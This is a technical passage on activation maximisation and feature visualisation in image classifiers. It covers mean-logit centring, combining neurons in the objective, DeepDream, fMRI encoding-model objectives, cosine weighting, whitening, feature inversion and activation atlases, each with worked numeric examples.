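With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, less than 1% of the original sum remains after 100,000 steps. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived this decay from the symmetry of the softmax and checked it on VGG-16, a convolutional classifier they trained on the Tiny ImageNet photographs. The measured sums followed the predicted exponential curves almost perfectly.

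The average of the class weight vectors is usually small at the start of training. If the initial vectors are random and independent, their average is about 3% as long as a typical vector for 1,000 classes (1/√1000) and about 32% as long for ten.

The mean logit is the mean weight vector times h, plus the mean bias. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) builds a training method on this relation. As the mean weight vector shrinks to zero, the mean logit becomes the same for every image. An arbitrary g would make the mean logit vary from image to image, so training that shrinks the mean weight vector to zero removes g.

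The toy elephant classifier shows how this affects a picture. Its logits were 3s + e (African elephant), 3s − e (Indian elephant) and 0 (teapot), where s stands for general elephant features such as the trunk and e for ears. Subtracting the logits' mean, 2s, gives s + e, s − e and −2s without changing the predictions. Weight decay favours this version because its squared weights add up to 8 instead of 20. The image for the African elephant now gives the trunk and ears equal weight, whereas the original gave the trunk three times as much weight as the ears.

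This is a good reply to the claim that logit gradients could be anything, at least for networks with this kind of training. But the logit still doesn't measure only what distinguishes a class, because the mean depends on which classes are in the dataset. If a kettle were added as a fourth class, also with a logit of 0, the mean would fall to 1.5s and the African elephant's logit would become 1.5s + e. A constant mean logit also does not make the LogSumExp a good model of photographs. And training examples do little to constrain even the differences between logits on images unlike any photograph, which is where activation maximisation often ends up.

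### When the shared part survives

Adam breaks the cancellation because it scales the step for each weight separately. In the example with gradients of −0.3h, 0.2h and 0.1h, Adam's first step has the same size for all three classes, so the mean moves because one weight vector moves up and two move down. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained language models of 125 to 760 million parameters and compared the length of the mean weight vector with the average length of the individual ones. The ratio was between 0.63 and 0.82 with ordinary Adam, and between 0.01 and 0.03 with a variant that uses one common scale for all tokens.

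They attribute the drift to differences in how often tokens occur. The drift may be smaller in image models, since image datasets usually have more balanced classes. But researchers commonly train vision transformers with relatives of Adam, so it would be unwise to assume that the mean is zero.

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found signs of a shared part in image classifiers. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, they trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from the logits of an ImageNet classifier, then added the same constant to every logit. For a ResNet-152 trained against adversarial examples, shifts of up to 0.3 in either direction mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. The shifts also changed shapes subtly, and in one scene three hockey players merged into one. The effect was weaker for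 a standard ResNet-152, though large negative shifts suppressed some of the content.

Teterwak and colleagues also changed the brightness of photographs and looked for the additive constant that best restored the original logits. In the adversarially trained network, this constant rose steadily with brightness. If they used a least-squares fit, the constant is the change in the mean logit, so the mean logit varied between images. They point out that the loss does not encourage this relationship. Maximising a raw logit in this network may therefore partly favour brightness or contrast changes that raise the logits of all 1,000 classes.

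Someone can also add the same term to every logit on purpose. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) summed the activations of all channels at the top-left position of a trained VGG19's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's output probabilities stayed the same, but Grad-CAM heatmaps based on the logits now highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. Further training would not correct this, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the added term is zero. Lerma and Lucas did not optimise any images, but the term would also enter the gradient when an image is optimised to maximise any class logit.

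Most recent work on logit shifts concerns heatmaps rather than optimised images. The algebra applies to both, but the measured effects may not. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) constructed two output layers that gave identical predictions on the same network. They tested the heatmaps on grids of photographs and measured the share of positive evidence that fell on the correct photograph, which was 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other.

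Oh and Noh's *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows how this can happen with a single channel. If the channel's weight increases equally for every class, the probabilities stay the same, but the heatmap gets brighter wherever the channel is active. Subtracting a large enough constant from all the weights turns the positive ones negative, and parts of the heatmap vanish.

Both papers recommend an output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. Shifting the logits then changes the probabilities, so training determines each logit. Oh and Noh usually got better heatmaps this way. The drawback is that the heatmap describes the new output layer, while the softmax layer still classifies the input.

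### Removing the shared part

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean logit and maximise

z_c − (1/C)Σ_k z_k

where C is the number of classes. Any g appears in both terms and cancels. Setpal and Liu (2026) prove the equivalent result for heatmaps in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*: subtracting the average heatmap of all classes, or that of one rival, removes the freedom.

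If a linear output layer feeds directly into the softmax, subtracting the mean weight vector and the mean bias once is enough. Kadav and colleagues checked such shifts on language models and found that the predictions agreed to within rounding error. Some models cap their logits before the softmax, and for these the subtraction has to come after the cap.

The centred logit and the log probability have the same gradient, ∇z_c − (1/C)Σ_k ∇z_k, when all classes are equally probable. As the optimisation proceeds, the log probability gives more weight to the competing classes with the highest logits and its gradient shrinks, while the centred logit keeps the same weights. The centred logit is therefore a reasonable replacement for the raw logit when the aim is to show what a class looks like in general. To distinguish a class from one known alternative, z_c − z_k is easier to interpret and is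 also unaffected by adding the same amount to every logit.

Before changing the objective, we should compare the length of the mean weight vector with that of a typical class's weight vector. If the mean vector's length is close to zero, centring will make little difference. Otherwise, we can optimise the raw and centred logits from the same starting noise and with the same settings, then compare the images. A pattern that appears for many classes with the raw logit and disappears after centring probably comes from the shared part. Comparing images for the logit and the log probability can also reveal a problem, but the differences are harder to interpret because they may also come from saturation or the changing weights of the rival classes.

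The shared part is sometimes worth keeping. *ZeroPoint* (2026), which describes a model for choosing among possible answers, notes that an offset common to all answers does not affect the choice but does matter for judging whether any of them is acceptable. The softmax distributes all its probability among the listed classes even when none fits. If training has made the overall level of the logits meaningful, as in the networks of Grathwohl and colleagues, centring discards information about whether the image looks like a photograph.

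## Optimising two or more neurons at once

A class logit combines many neurons with weights that come from training. When we pick the neurons ourselves, we also have to decide how to combine them. The simplest way is to add their activations, a and b, and maximise

f(x) = a(x) + b(x)

If the joint objective is the sum of two neurons' activations, a + b, its gradient is ∇a + ∇b. The sum rises by the same amount whether a alone rises by 2 or both activations rise by 1, so a high sum does not guarantee an image that activates both neurons.

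### When one neuron takes over

Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem with the generator network they had used for their elephant images. When they added the logits of two classes, one often dominated the search. For example, if the "bell pepper" neuron is easier to activate than the "candle" neuron, the final image shows a bell pepper and no candles.

Their remedy was a penalty on the difference between the two activations:

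a + b − γ|a − b| − λ‖y‖

Here y is the code, the list of numbers from which the generator makes the image, and the last term keeps it small. The number γ sets the strength of the balance penalty. While a is larger than b, the gradient of the first three terms is

(1 − γ)∇a + (1 + γ)∇b

With γ = 0.5, the weaker neuron's gradient counts three times as much as the stronger one's. With γ = 1, the stronger activation has no effect on the three terms, which sum to twice the smaller activation. With γ above 1, lowering the stronger activation increases the objective.

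An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose neuron A reaches an activation of 30 when we optimise it alone, neuron B reaches 10, and each of these images leaves the other neuron at 0. Suppose also that a mixed image activates A to 14 and B to 9.

| Image | a | b | Plain sum | Balanced, γ = 1 | Each divided by its own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 30 | 0 | **30** | 0 | 1.00 |
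| B alone | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 14 | 9 | 23 | **18** | **1.37** |

The image for A alone scores highest under the plain sum. In this example, the mixed image scores highest if we add the balance penalty with any γ above 0.28. It also scores highest if we maximise a/30 + b/10, which removes A's advantage from its larger scale.

Neither remedy is perfect. If the best mixed image had activations of only 14 and 4, its rescaled score would be 0.87, and both single-neuron images would score higher. With the balance penalty, the mixed image would still score higher, at 8 against 0, but the penalty uses raw activations, which may not be comparable between neurons. An image with activations of 20 and 6 brings both neurons to at least 60% of their maximum, yet its balanced score is only 12. An image with activations of 14 and 9 scores 18, even though A is below half its maximum. Applying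 the penalty after dividing each activation by its neuron's maximum reverses that order. The maxima depend on the regulariser and the number of steps, so we should measure them with the same settings as the joint image.

### Changing the weights

Dividing by the maxima is one case of a weighted sum, w·a + u·b. Without a penalty on the image, only the signs and the ratio of the weights affect which image is best, since doubling both weights doubles every score. In a small course project, *Neuron Activations to CLIP Embeddings*, Malov (2025) therefore set the two weights to sin φ and cos φ and moved φ around the circle. The optimised images fell into four distinct phases. Malov guessed that the phase depends on which neuron has the larger weight and on the sign of that weight. Malov also passed the images through CLIP, a model that represents pictures and phrases as vectors in a common space.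 When reduced to two dimensions, the images' vectors formed a ring with three clusters.

Simple geometry may explain why the images do not blend smoothly. In the invented example, the image with activations of 14 and 9 has the highest weighted sum whenever B's weight is between 1.8 and 14 times A's. No weights give the image with 14 and 4 the highest sum, because B's weight would have to be more than 4 times A's to beat the image for A alone, but less than 2.3 times A's to beat the image for B alone.

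If we plot each image as a point (a, b), this mixed image lies below the straight line between the two single-neuron images. A weighted sum with positive weights can never rank such a point first. As the weights change, the best image jumps from one neuron's image to the other's. The balanced objective can still find the mixed image, because it is not a fixed weighted sum. (Malov studied one pair of neurons, and each image may also have depended on its starting noise, so this is only a possible explanation.)

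### Four kinds of mixture

Nguyen and colleagues got varied images with the balance penalty and sorted them into four kinds. Many of their pairs included the brambling, a small finch.

- **A new but sensible object.** One object keeps its shape and takes on the colour of the other. Goldfish and brambling gave a red brambling, and spider monkey and brambling gave a yellow spider monkey.
- **An unrealistic hybrid.** Gazelle and brambling gave a brambling with gazelle horns. Scuba diver and brambling gave a brambling underwater.
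- **One scene with both objects.** Dining table and brambling gave a brambling sitting on a dining table, and apron and brambling gave an apron with a picture of a brambling on it.
- **A new facet of one neuron.** A facet is one of several kinds of input to which a neuron responds. American lobster and candle gave people eating a lobster from a plate, rather than a lobster on fire. Prison and candle gave a prison seen from outside at night.

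The last kind is the most useful for interpretation. The ordinary image for "American lobster" may show only the animal, and adding the candle term moves the optimisation towards a different sort of lobster photograph. (Diversity terms, which push several images for the same neuron apart, are a more direct way to look for facets.) But the generator also learned from photographs, so a dinner scene may partly reflect what it can easily produce. The picture of the night-time prison also doesn't show how strongly the candle neuron responded to it.

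### Neuron arithmetic and interpolation

The same approach works for hidden neurons. In *Feature Visualization*, optimising the sum of a channel that responds to black-and-white images and one that responds to mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic. The article compares this to arithmetic on word vectors, where adding and subtracting them can give the vector of a related word. Because the channels are added in the objective, optimisation can produce a single pattern with both properties, whereas averaging the two finished pictures would give a faded overlay of both.

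Interpolation produces a series of images between two channels. Frame i has the objective

(1 − t_i)·a + t_i·b

With five frames, t might be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the program optimises each frame separately, an eye may appear in the top left of one frame and the bottom right of the next. These layout differences can hide the smaller differences caused by changing the weights.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes a way to line the frames up. Each frame is the sum of a part of its own and a part that all the frames share:

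P_i = σ(P_unique,i + P_shared)

The function σ squeezes the values into the range from 0 to 1. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it fixes the rough layout and leaves the detail to each frame. Sharing this part makes the optimisation more likely to end in a solution where the frames match, without changing the objective.

The article illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, that each minimise L(z) = (z² − 1)². Each can end at 1 or −1, and separately they are as likely to end with different signs as with the same sign. To see the effect of sharing, write x = p + s and y = q + s, and apply gradient descent to p, q and s. The shared number s receives both gradients, so for small steps of size η the changes are

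Δx = −η(2L′(x) + L′(y))

Δy = −η(2L′(y) + L′(x))

At the starting point x = 0.5, y = −0.1, the derivatives are L′(x) = −1.5 and L′(y) = 0.396. On its own, y would move down towards −1. With the shared part, Δy is −η(0.792 − 1.5) = 0.708η, so y moves up, crosses zero and ends at 1, as x does.

*Feature Visualization* made its interpolations by combining shared and separate parts with a small alignment term, which rewards frames for having similar activations in lower layers. The alignment term changes the objective, because each frame now depends on the others. The shared parts and the alignment term both make neighbouring frames more alike, so a smooth transition between frames is weak evidence that the network has a smooth range of features between the two channels. The interpolation is worth repeating without them, as Malov in effect did. The method also covers only a few directions at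 a time, while the article points out that hundreds interact in a real layer.

### DeepDream: the sum of squares over a layer

DeepDream includes every neuron in a layer, so nobody has to choose a pair. Its objective and gradient are

f = Σ_i a_i²

∇f = 2 Σ_i a_i∇a_i

Each neuron's gradient is weighted in proportion to its current activation. A neuron at 10 has ten times the influence of a neuron at 1, and a neuron at 0 has none. This is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the activations, with the weights reset to the layer's current activations at every step. The code in *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* does this by setting the gradient at the chosen layer equal to the activations and backpropagating from there. It omits the factor of 2 that comes from differentiating a square, but this makes no difference because the code also rescales every step to a standard size.

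Squaring makes it easier for one neuron to dominate the sum. In the invented example, the image for A alone now scores 900 instead of 30, while the mixed image scores 196 + 81 = 277 instead of 23. If the layer's values can be negative, squaring also rewards making them more negative.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from photographs and paintings instead of noise. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, neurons that respond to birds are already somewhat active, so the first step makes the cloud more bird-like. This activates the same neurons more strongly, and eventually a detailed bird appears. Both the starting picture and the training data influenced what emerged. Horizons filled with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. A network trained mostly on animals tended to produce animals.

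Lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers added whole objects. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore used the technique to get a sense of how abstract a layer's features are. It is much less useful for studying how two particular neurons interact, because each neuron's weight depends on the image and keeps changing. Starting from random noise removes the photograph's influence, but small random differences in the noise can still affect which neurons gain the most weight.

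### Together, as alternatives or not at all

A picture of a brambling on a dining table can activate both neurons even if the network never combines the two. For hidden neurons, the activations a and b in the objective depend only on the layers up to those neurons, so the weights of later layers do not affect the gradient. If we replaced all the later weights with random numbers, the same starting noise and settings would still produce exactly the same image. The image therefore contains no information about what the network does with the two activations afterwards.

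Suppose that A and B are either off (0) or on (1). A neuron in a later layer might use them in any of these ways:

| Use by the later neuron | Only A on | Only B on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both (AND) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Treats them as alternatives (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs exactly one (XOR) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses A and disregards B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Olah and colleagues found circuits in InceptionV1 that implement AND, OR and XOR over high-level visual features. The car neuron responds to windows and wheels together, with the windows above the wheels. They also showed that the network detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, and that a later stage responds to either. Maximising the sum of the two dog detectors might produce an image with two dogs or a two-headed dog, although the later stage needs only one ordinary dog. If the later neuron computed XOR instead, the blended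 image would not activate it.

When A and B are class logits, the only later step is the softmax, so raising one logit lowers the other class's probability. An image with equal logits for "brambling" and "dining table" can give each class a probability of at most 50%.

Some simple checks narrow down the possibilities:

1. Record each neuron's activation on the finished image. A total of 23 could be 14 + 9 or 23 + 0.
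2. Optimise each neuron alone, with the same settings, and record the other neuron's activation too. If the image for A already brings B to 8 out of 10, the joint image will not add much.
3. Look for natural inputs that activate both. Suppose that we take the 100 photographs with the highest activation for each neuron, out of 10,000. If the two neurons were unrelated, we would expect one photograph on both lists. Thirty would suggest that they respond to things that occur together.

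The overlap alone does not show how the network uses the neurons. Left-facing and right-facing dogs may rarely appear in the same photograph, yet the network combines their detectors. Tables and chairs often appear together, but there may be no later neuron that depends on both. To tell these cases apart, we have to record the later neuron on photographs with only A active, only B active and both active, and compare the results with the table. Changing the activations directly would be a cleaner test, because the photographs will also differ in other ways.

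### Summing the neurons behind a decision

In a recent use of the plain sum, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) starts by identifying which neurons led to a photograph's classification, scoring each one with integrated gradients. The score for neuron j is its activation z_j multiplied by the average derivative of the class logit with respect to z_j as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values. If the layer feeds directly into the logits, the derivative is the output weight, so the score is w_cj·z_j. For example, a neuron with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2 to the logit.

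They then optimised an image to maximise the plain sum of the activations of the six highest-scoring neurons. The program kept the strengths of the waves in the image fixed and adjusted only their phases, which determine where the waves line up. They used a trained mapping into CLIP's vector space to match the optimised image with short descriptions. For one photograph of a cat, this gave "whisker spots", while an earlier method that used the features of the whole photograph gave "cushions".

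A neuron with zero activation gets a score of zero, so the six chosen neurons were all active together on at least one natural input. They also contribute to the same logit, which is a reason to study them as a group.

Yamauchi and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet test photographs to test whether classifiers assigned the optimised images to the class that they had originally predicted. They repeated the experiment with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to express activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. The objective was then the sum of six SAE latents, the learned units that correspond to those directions.

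| Classifier | Six neurons | Six SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50, DINO training | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
| Small vision transformer, DINO training | 8% | 89% |

DINO is a training method that does not need class labels. The neurons worked well for the convolutional networks but failed almost completely for the transformers. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to the way transformers mix several features in each neuron. The objective may also play a part, because it weights the six neurons equally regardless of their contributions and leaves out all other neurons, which can raise the logits of rival classes.

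A high percentage is good evidence that the image preserves the evidence for the class. It does not show that all six activations rose, since a few might be enough for the classification. Recording each activation separately would show whether they all did.

### Weighted sums that predict brain responses

Neuroscientists use similar objectives to study the visual system. They cannot backpropagate through a brain, so they first train an encoding model, which predicts brain responses from the activations of an artificial network. The responses come from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

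Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, took activations from 21 layers of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and shrank them to about 78,000 numbers per image. They fitted the weights on fMRI recordings of people watching two hours of film clips. The predicted response of a voxel is

r(x) = β·f(x)

where f(x) is the list of 78,000 numbers and β is the voxel's list of weights. So each voxel corresponds to a weighted sum of features from all over the network, from edges to whole objects.

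Many voxels share part of their selectivity, and maximising the raw prediction could mostly show this common part. Shinkle and Lescroart therefore standardised each weight vector, subtracted the average vector and rescaled the result to length one. Suppose two regions have weights of (5, 1) and (5, −1) for contrast and faces. Their average is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which removes the contrast weight they share. As with subtracting the mean logit, the result depends on what else is included in the average.

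Shinkle and Lescroart made images for five brain regions and showed them to people in a scanner. Images for the fusiform face area (FFA) contained recognisable parts of faces. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one participant, but only for the FFA in the other. In another experiment, they averaged the predictions for four people and showed the resulting images to four others. Three regions responded significantly more strongly to their own images: an area that responds to bodies, the early visual area V3 and the FFA. These are measured responses, so they are much stronger evidence than a high value of the objective.

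Other objectives combine whole regions. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) added the average predicted responses of two regions to raise both, or subtracted one from the other to raise one and lower the other. The regions were the FFA, the primary visual cortex (V1) and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds to scenes. *NeuroVolve* optimised a vector that describes an image, and a diffusion model then turned the vector into a picture. The picture might not have the same effect as the vector, so the pictures were tested on a second encoding model not used in the optimisation. In one example the predicted responses of V1 and the FFA both rose, and in another the PPA's rose while the FFA's fell, as intended. Like recording each unit separately, this test checks each region's response, and using a different model adds a safeguard. The test still relies on predicted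 responses, and a region's average can rise without every voxel in it responding.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied an encoding model that predicts responses at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface. When they maximised the average predicted response of one region alone, the responses of many other regions tended to rise too, because the predictions for nearby regions are correlated. So they maximised the average over the target region minus the average over all other points, with a small penalty on the strength of the waves in the image.

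The subtraction discourages a general rise but hardly affects small regions. The motion-sensitive area MT has only 38 points in this model. The optimised FFA image raised the FFA to 0.339 but also raised MT's average to 0.189, which adds 38 × 0.189 / 20,000 ≈ 0.0004 to the penalty. An earlier version that penalised MT and the visual area V4 directly brought MT down to 0.05, but the FFA reached only 0.289.

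The images for early visual areas were less selective. The model predicted a stronger response to the V2 image in V1 (0.158) than in V2 (0.138), and a stronger response to the V3 image in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179).

For the FFA, Bladon and Bent compared the optimised image with other inputs:

| Input | Predicted FFA response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
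| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image contained face-like features and produced a predicted response about four times that of the photograph. The comparison used only one photograph, and nobody measured a real brain's response to the optimised image. Bladon and Bent interpret the result as a super-stimulus, a pattern that pushes the model beyond its response to natural images, rather than as a typical face. The restart with the highest predicted response did not clearly produce the most face-like image.

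## Optimising for a direction or a recorded activation vector

A layer of InceptionV1 can have 512 channels. To visualise a combination of all of them, we write the target as a vector v with one number per channel and look for an image whose activation vector h matches it. The result depends on how we measure the match and on where v comes from.

### The dot product

The simplest measure is the dot product h·v. In a convolutional layer, we can maximise it at one position of the image or average it over all N positions:

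f = (1/N) Σ_p h_p·v

When the objective uses a single position, only the patch of the image that reaches the neurons there affects it, so the pattern usually appears once. With an average over positions, the pattern raises the objective wherever it appears, so the image tends to fill up with copies.

Averaging over positions also weakens the link between the neurons in the combination. Suppose v gives equal weight to a window neuron and a wheel neuron. An image with activations of (10, 0) on its left half and (0, 10) on its right half gets the same average as an image with (5, 5) everywhere, although no position in the first image activates both neurons. Optimising at a single position is therefore a stricter way to study what neurons represent together. The *Simple Activation Atlas*, a sample notebook for the feature-visualisation library Lucid, applies its objective only at the centre of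 an 80-pixel image.

### Weighting by the angle

Even at a single position, the dot product h·v can be larger for an activation vector h that is less closely aligned with the target direction v. For example, v = (1, 1)/√2 weights two neurons equally. If one neuron's activation is 10 and the other's is 0, h·v is 10/√2 ≈ 7.07. If both activations are 4, h points exactly along v, but h·v is only 8/√2 ≈ 5.66.

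Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle θ between h and v:

(h·v)^(n+1) / (|h||v|)^n = (h·v)·cosⁿθ

The vector (10, 0) is 45° away from v, so its cosine with v is 0.71. The vector (4, 4) points along v, so its cosine is 1.

| n | h = (10, 0) | h = (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain dot product) | **7.07** | 5.66 |
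| 1 | 5.00 | **5.66** |
| 2 | 3.54 | **5.66** |

Lucid's code uses n = 4. At that setting, a lone neuron would need an activation of 32 to equal two neurons at 4.

The cosine alone would not work well because it ignores length. An image that barely activates either neuron, at (0.04, 0.04), has a perfect cosine with the diagonal direction. For this reason, Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) kept the dot product in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* when they tested which combinations of two InceptionV1 neurons an image can produce. They divided each neuron's activation by its maximum, set 60 target directions around the circle and optimised an image for each one, with n = 4 and five noise seeds.

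One pair of neurons responded to gratings with opposite orientations. The optimisation reached every combination of signs except the one with both activations positive, which is also the only one that passes both values through the next ReLU. Hamblin and colleagues suspect that the network has learned to prevent it. Another pair rarely fired together on photographs either, but optimised images could activate both. Two further pairs were uncorrelated on photographs and still behaved differently. In one, raising one activation lowered the other in proportion, while in the other both could be high at once. (Five failed attempts do not prove that a combination is impossible, but they are better evidence than its absence from a set of photographs.)

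The cosine weighting can also find mixtures that no weighted sum would rank first. In the earlier example, the single-neuron images had activations of 30 and 10, and at least one of them outranked an image with activations of 14 and 4 whatever the weights. Dividing the mixed image's activations by those maxima gives the vector (0.47, 0.40). For v = (1, 1)/√2 and n = 4, the mixed image scores 0.61 and each single-neuron image scores 0.18.

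The cosine alone can be the better choice for measuring existing inputs. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) compares how strongly a direction responds to two sets of inputs, and points out that the ratio of the average dot products depends on the lengths of the activation vectors in each set, while the cosine does not depend on length. Since the inputs already exist, no optimiser can push the activation vectors towards almost zero length.

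### Whitening the activation space

Neurons differ in how active they usually are, and many rise and fall together, so activation space is stretched, with large values along some directions and small ones along others. The covariance matrix describes this stretching. Each entry gives how much two dimensions of the layer vary together, as *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) explains.

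Whitening undoes the stretching. Lucid's code puts N recorded activation vectors into the rows of a matrix A, computes M = AᵀA/N and replaces v by M⁻¹v. (M is a covariance matrix without the usual subtraction of the mean.) The objective becomes

h·M⁻¹v = (M^(−1/2)h)·(M^(−1/2)v)

This is an ordinary dot product between rescaled vectors, in a space where the recorded activations have the same mean square in every direction.

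Suppose one neuron has a mean square activation of 100 and another of 1, and the two are unrelated. Their typical activations are 10 and 1. A recorded vector v = (10, 2) has the first neuron at its typical level and the second at twice its typical level. The plain dot product weights the first neuron five times as heavily as the second. Whitening changes the weights to (10/100, 2/1) = (0.1, 2), so the second neuron, whose activation is the unusual one, dominates.

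It also accounts for neurons that tend to fire together. If two neurons each have a mean square of 1 and the mean of their product is 0.8, the target (1, 0) becomes about (2.8, −2.2). The objective now penalises activation of the second neuron, because the first rarely fires without it.

Carter and colleagues found that whitening could improve the images, but wrote that they did not yet fully understand why. One plausible reason is that most recorded vectors share a large common part, so a plain dot product would mainly reward that part. Shinkle and Lescroart removed a common part of this kind from their brain-response weights by subtracting the average.

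Weighting by the inverse has drawbacks. It greatly magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary, including any whose small variance is poorly estimated. In Lucid's code, the cosine compares h with M⁻¹v, so the weighting pulls h towards the whitened target and away from the recorded vector itself. The code also doesn't divide by the target's length, averages over the 512 channels instead of summing, and replaces any value below 0.1 with 0.1. As a result, the angle affects the score only if the target's length times the cosine exceeds about 51, and it is worth checking whether it does when reusing the code.

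### Feature inversion

Maximising along a direction places no limit on the length of h. Feature inversion looks for an image with a particular activation vector, so it fixes the length as well. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded the activations v that a photograph produces in a whole layer, started again from noise and minimised

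‖h − v‖² / ‖v‖² + λ·R(x)

where R is a regulariser. Multiplying out the distance shows how this relates to the dot product:

‖h − v‖² = |h|² − 2h·v + |v|²

Inversion also rewards the dot product, but it penalises the length of h. For v = (4, 4), the vector (8, 8) has a dot product of 64, compared with 32 for (4, 4). The cosine is the same for both because they point the same way. The squared distance, which inversion minimises, is 32 for (8, 8) and 0 for (4, 4), so only inversion stops at the recorded vector. Images produced by maximisation exaggerate whatever v contains.

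Inversion is a good way to find out what a layer retains. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted all the layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, for 100 photographs. With a weak enough regulariser, the remaining relative error was 10–20% even for the deepest layers. At suitable settings, the network gave the reconstruction the same class as the original in over 80% of cases.

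The reconstructions from deep layers still looked odd. In a related network, VGG-VD-16, reconstructions of a spoonbill photograph contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. So very different images can have almost the same activation vector, and a single reconstruction shows only one of them.

Inversion can also use only some of the neurons. In CaffeNet, the early layers consist of two separate groups of channels. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a picture from each group alone, one group preserved mostly colour and the other sharp edges and brightness. Visualising each channel separately would show this difference less directly.

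The method doesn't suit a vector that no image can produce. A class's output weights usually include negative numbers, but activations after a ReLU are never negative, so no image has h = w_cat. Mahendran and Vedaldi make this argument about object detectors built on HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in an image. Even if the negative weights are set to zero, usually no image produces exactly the remaining values. Maximising h·w still makes sense, and it takes the negative weights into account.

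They also started from the photograph itself and maximised the dot product with a recorded vector, calling the result a caricature. Features that were active together in the photograph became stronger together. Unlike DeepDream, the caricature method keeps the original activations as its weights throughout the optimisation.

The terminology is not consistent. Carter and colleagues describe their images as feature inversion, but their formula, like Lucid's code, maximises activation along a direction. Gustav and colleagues instead minimised the squared distance to the recorded activation vector in their atlases of tissue images, using 8,192 steps per image.

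### From one photograph to an atlas

If each of 512 neurons could only be on or off, there would be 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations. Recorded vectors narrow these down to combinations that some input has actually produced. (Probes, random draws and sparse autoencoders are other sources of directions.)

An activation grid lets a viewer compare what a layer detects in different parts of a photograph. To make one, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, recorded the activation vector at every position of the layer, optimised an image for each vector and arranged the images in the same layout as the positions.

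The images do not show how strongly the layer responded. The vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) produce the same image under the dot product, because the second only multiplies the objective by ten. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore also includes a version in which each cell's area is proportional to the length of its vector.

Lucid's *Activation Grids* contains code that takes a photograph of a dog and a cat and makes an image for the activation vector recorded at each of 196 positions in the layer mixed4d. If the program optimises the images independently, some dog snouts may face left and others right. A second version describes each vector as a mixture of six groups, and builds each image from its own part and a part it shares with the images for similar vectors. Some of the similarity between the images therefore comes from the method, as it does with interpolation.

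A grid covers only one photograph. Carter and colleagues extended the approach to a million with their activation atlas:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1. From each, record the activation vector at one random position of a layer, avoiding the edges.
2. Arrange the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones are close together. UMAP and t-SNE are two standard methods for this.
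3. Draw a grid over the map and average the original vectors, with all their dimensions, in each cell.
4. Optimise one image for each average, and place it in its cell. The size of the cell can show how many vectors it contains.

In the atlas for mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, animal heads lead on to fur, then to legs and feet on the ground, then to bare ground, beaches and water. Other regions contain text, people and fruit. The atlas also helps show which features a layer combines. Sand and water have separate regions in mixed4c, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the output, one region shows the two together in a single image.

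### Linking the cells to classes

An image of windows does not tell us what the network uses windows for. To find out, Carter and colleagues estimated how much each recorded vector h contributes to the logit of a class c:

attribution = h·∇_h logit_c

With h = (4, 2) and a gradient of (0.5, −0.3), the attribution is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A cell's attribution to a class is the average over the vectors in the cell, and its label is the class with the highest average.

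For mixed5b, the estimate is exact apart from the bias, because the logits are a linear function of its activations. In earlier layers, the estimate depends on the rest of the photograph. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 5) and feeds directly into the logit. With a = b = 4, its output is 3 and the attributions are 4 and 4. With a = 4 and b = 0, the output and gradient are zero, so the same activation of a has zero attribution. Averaging attributions over a cell combines such cases.

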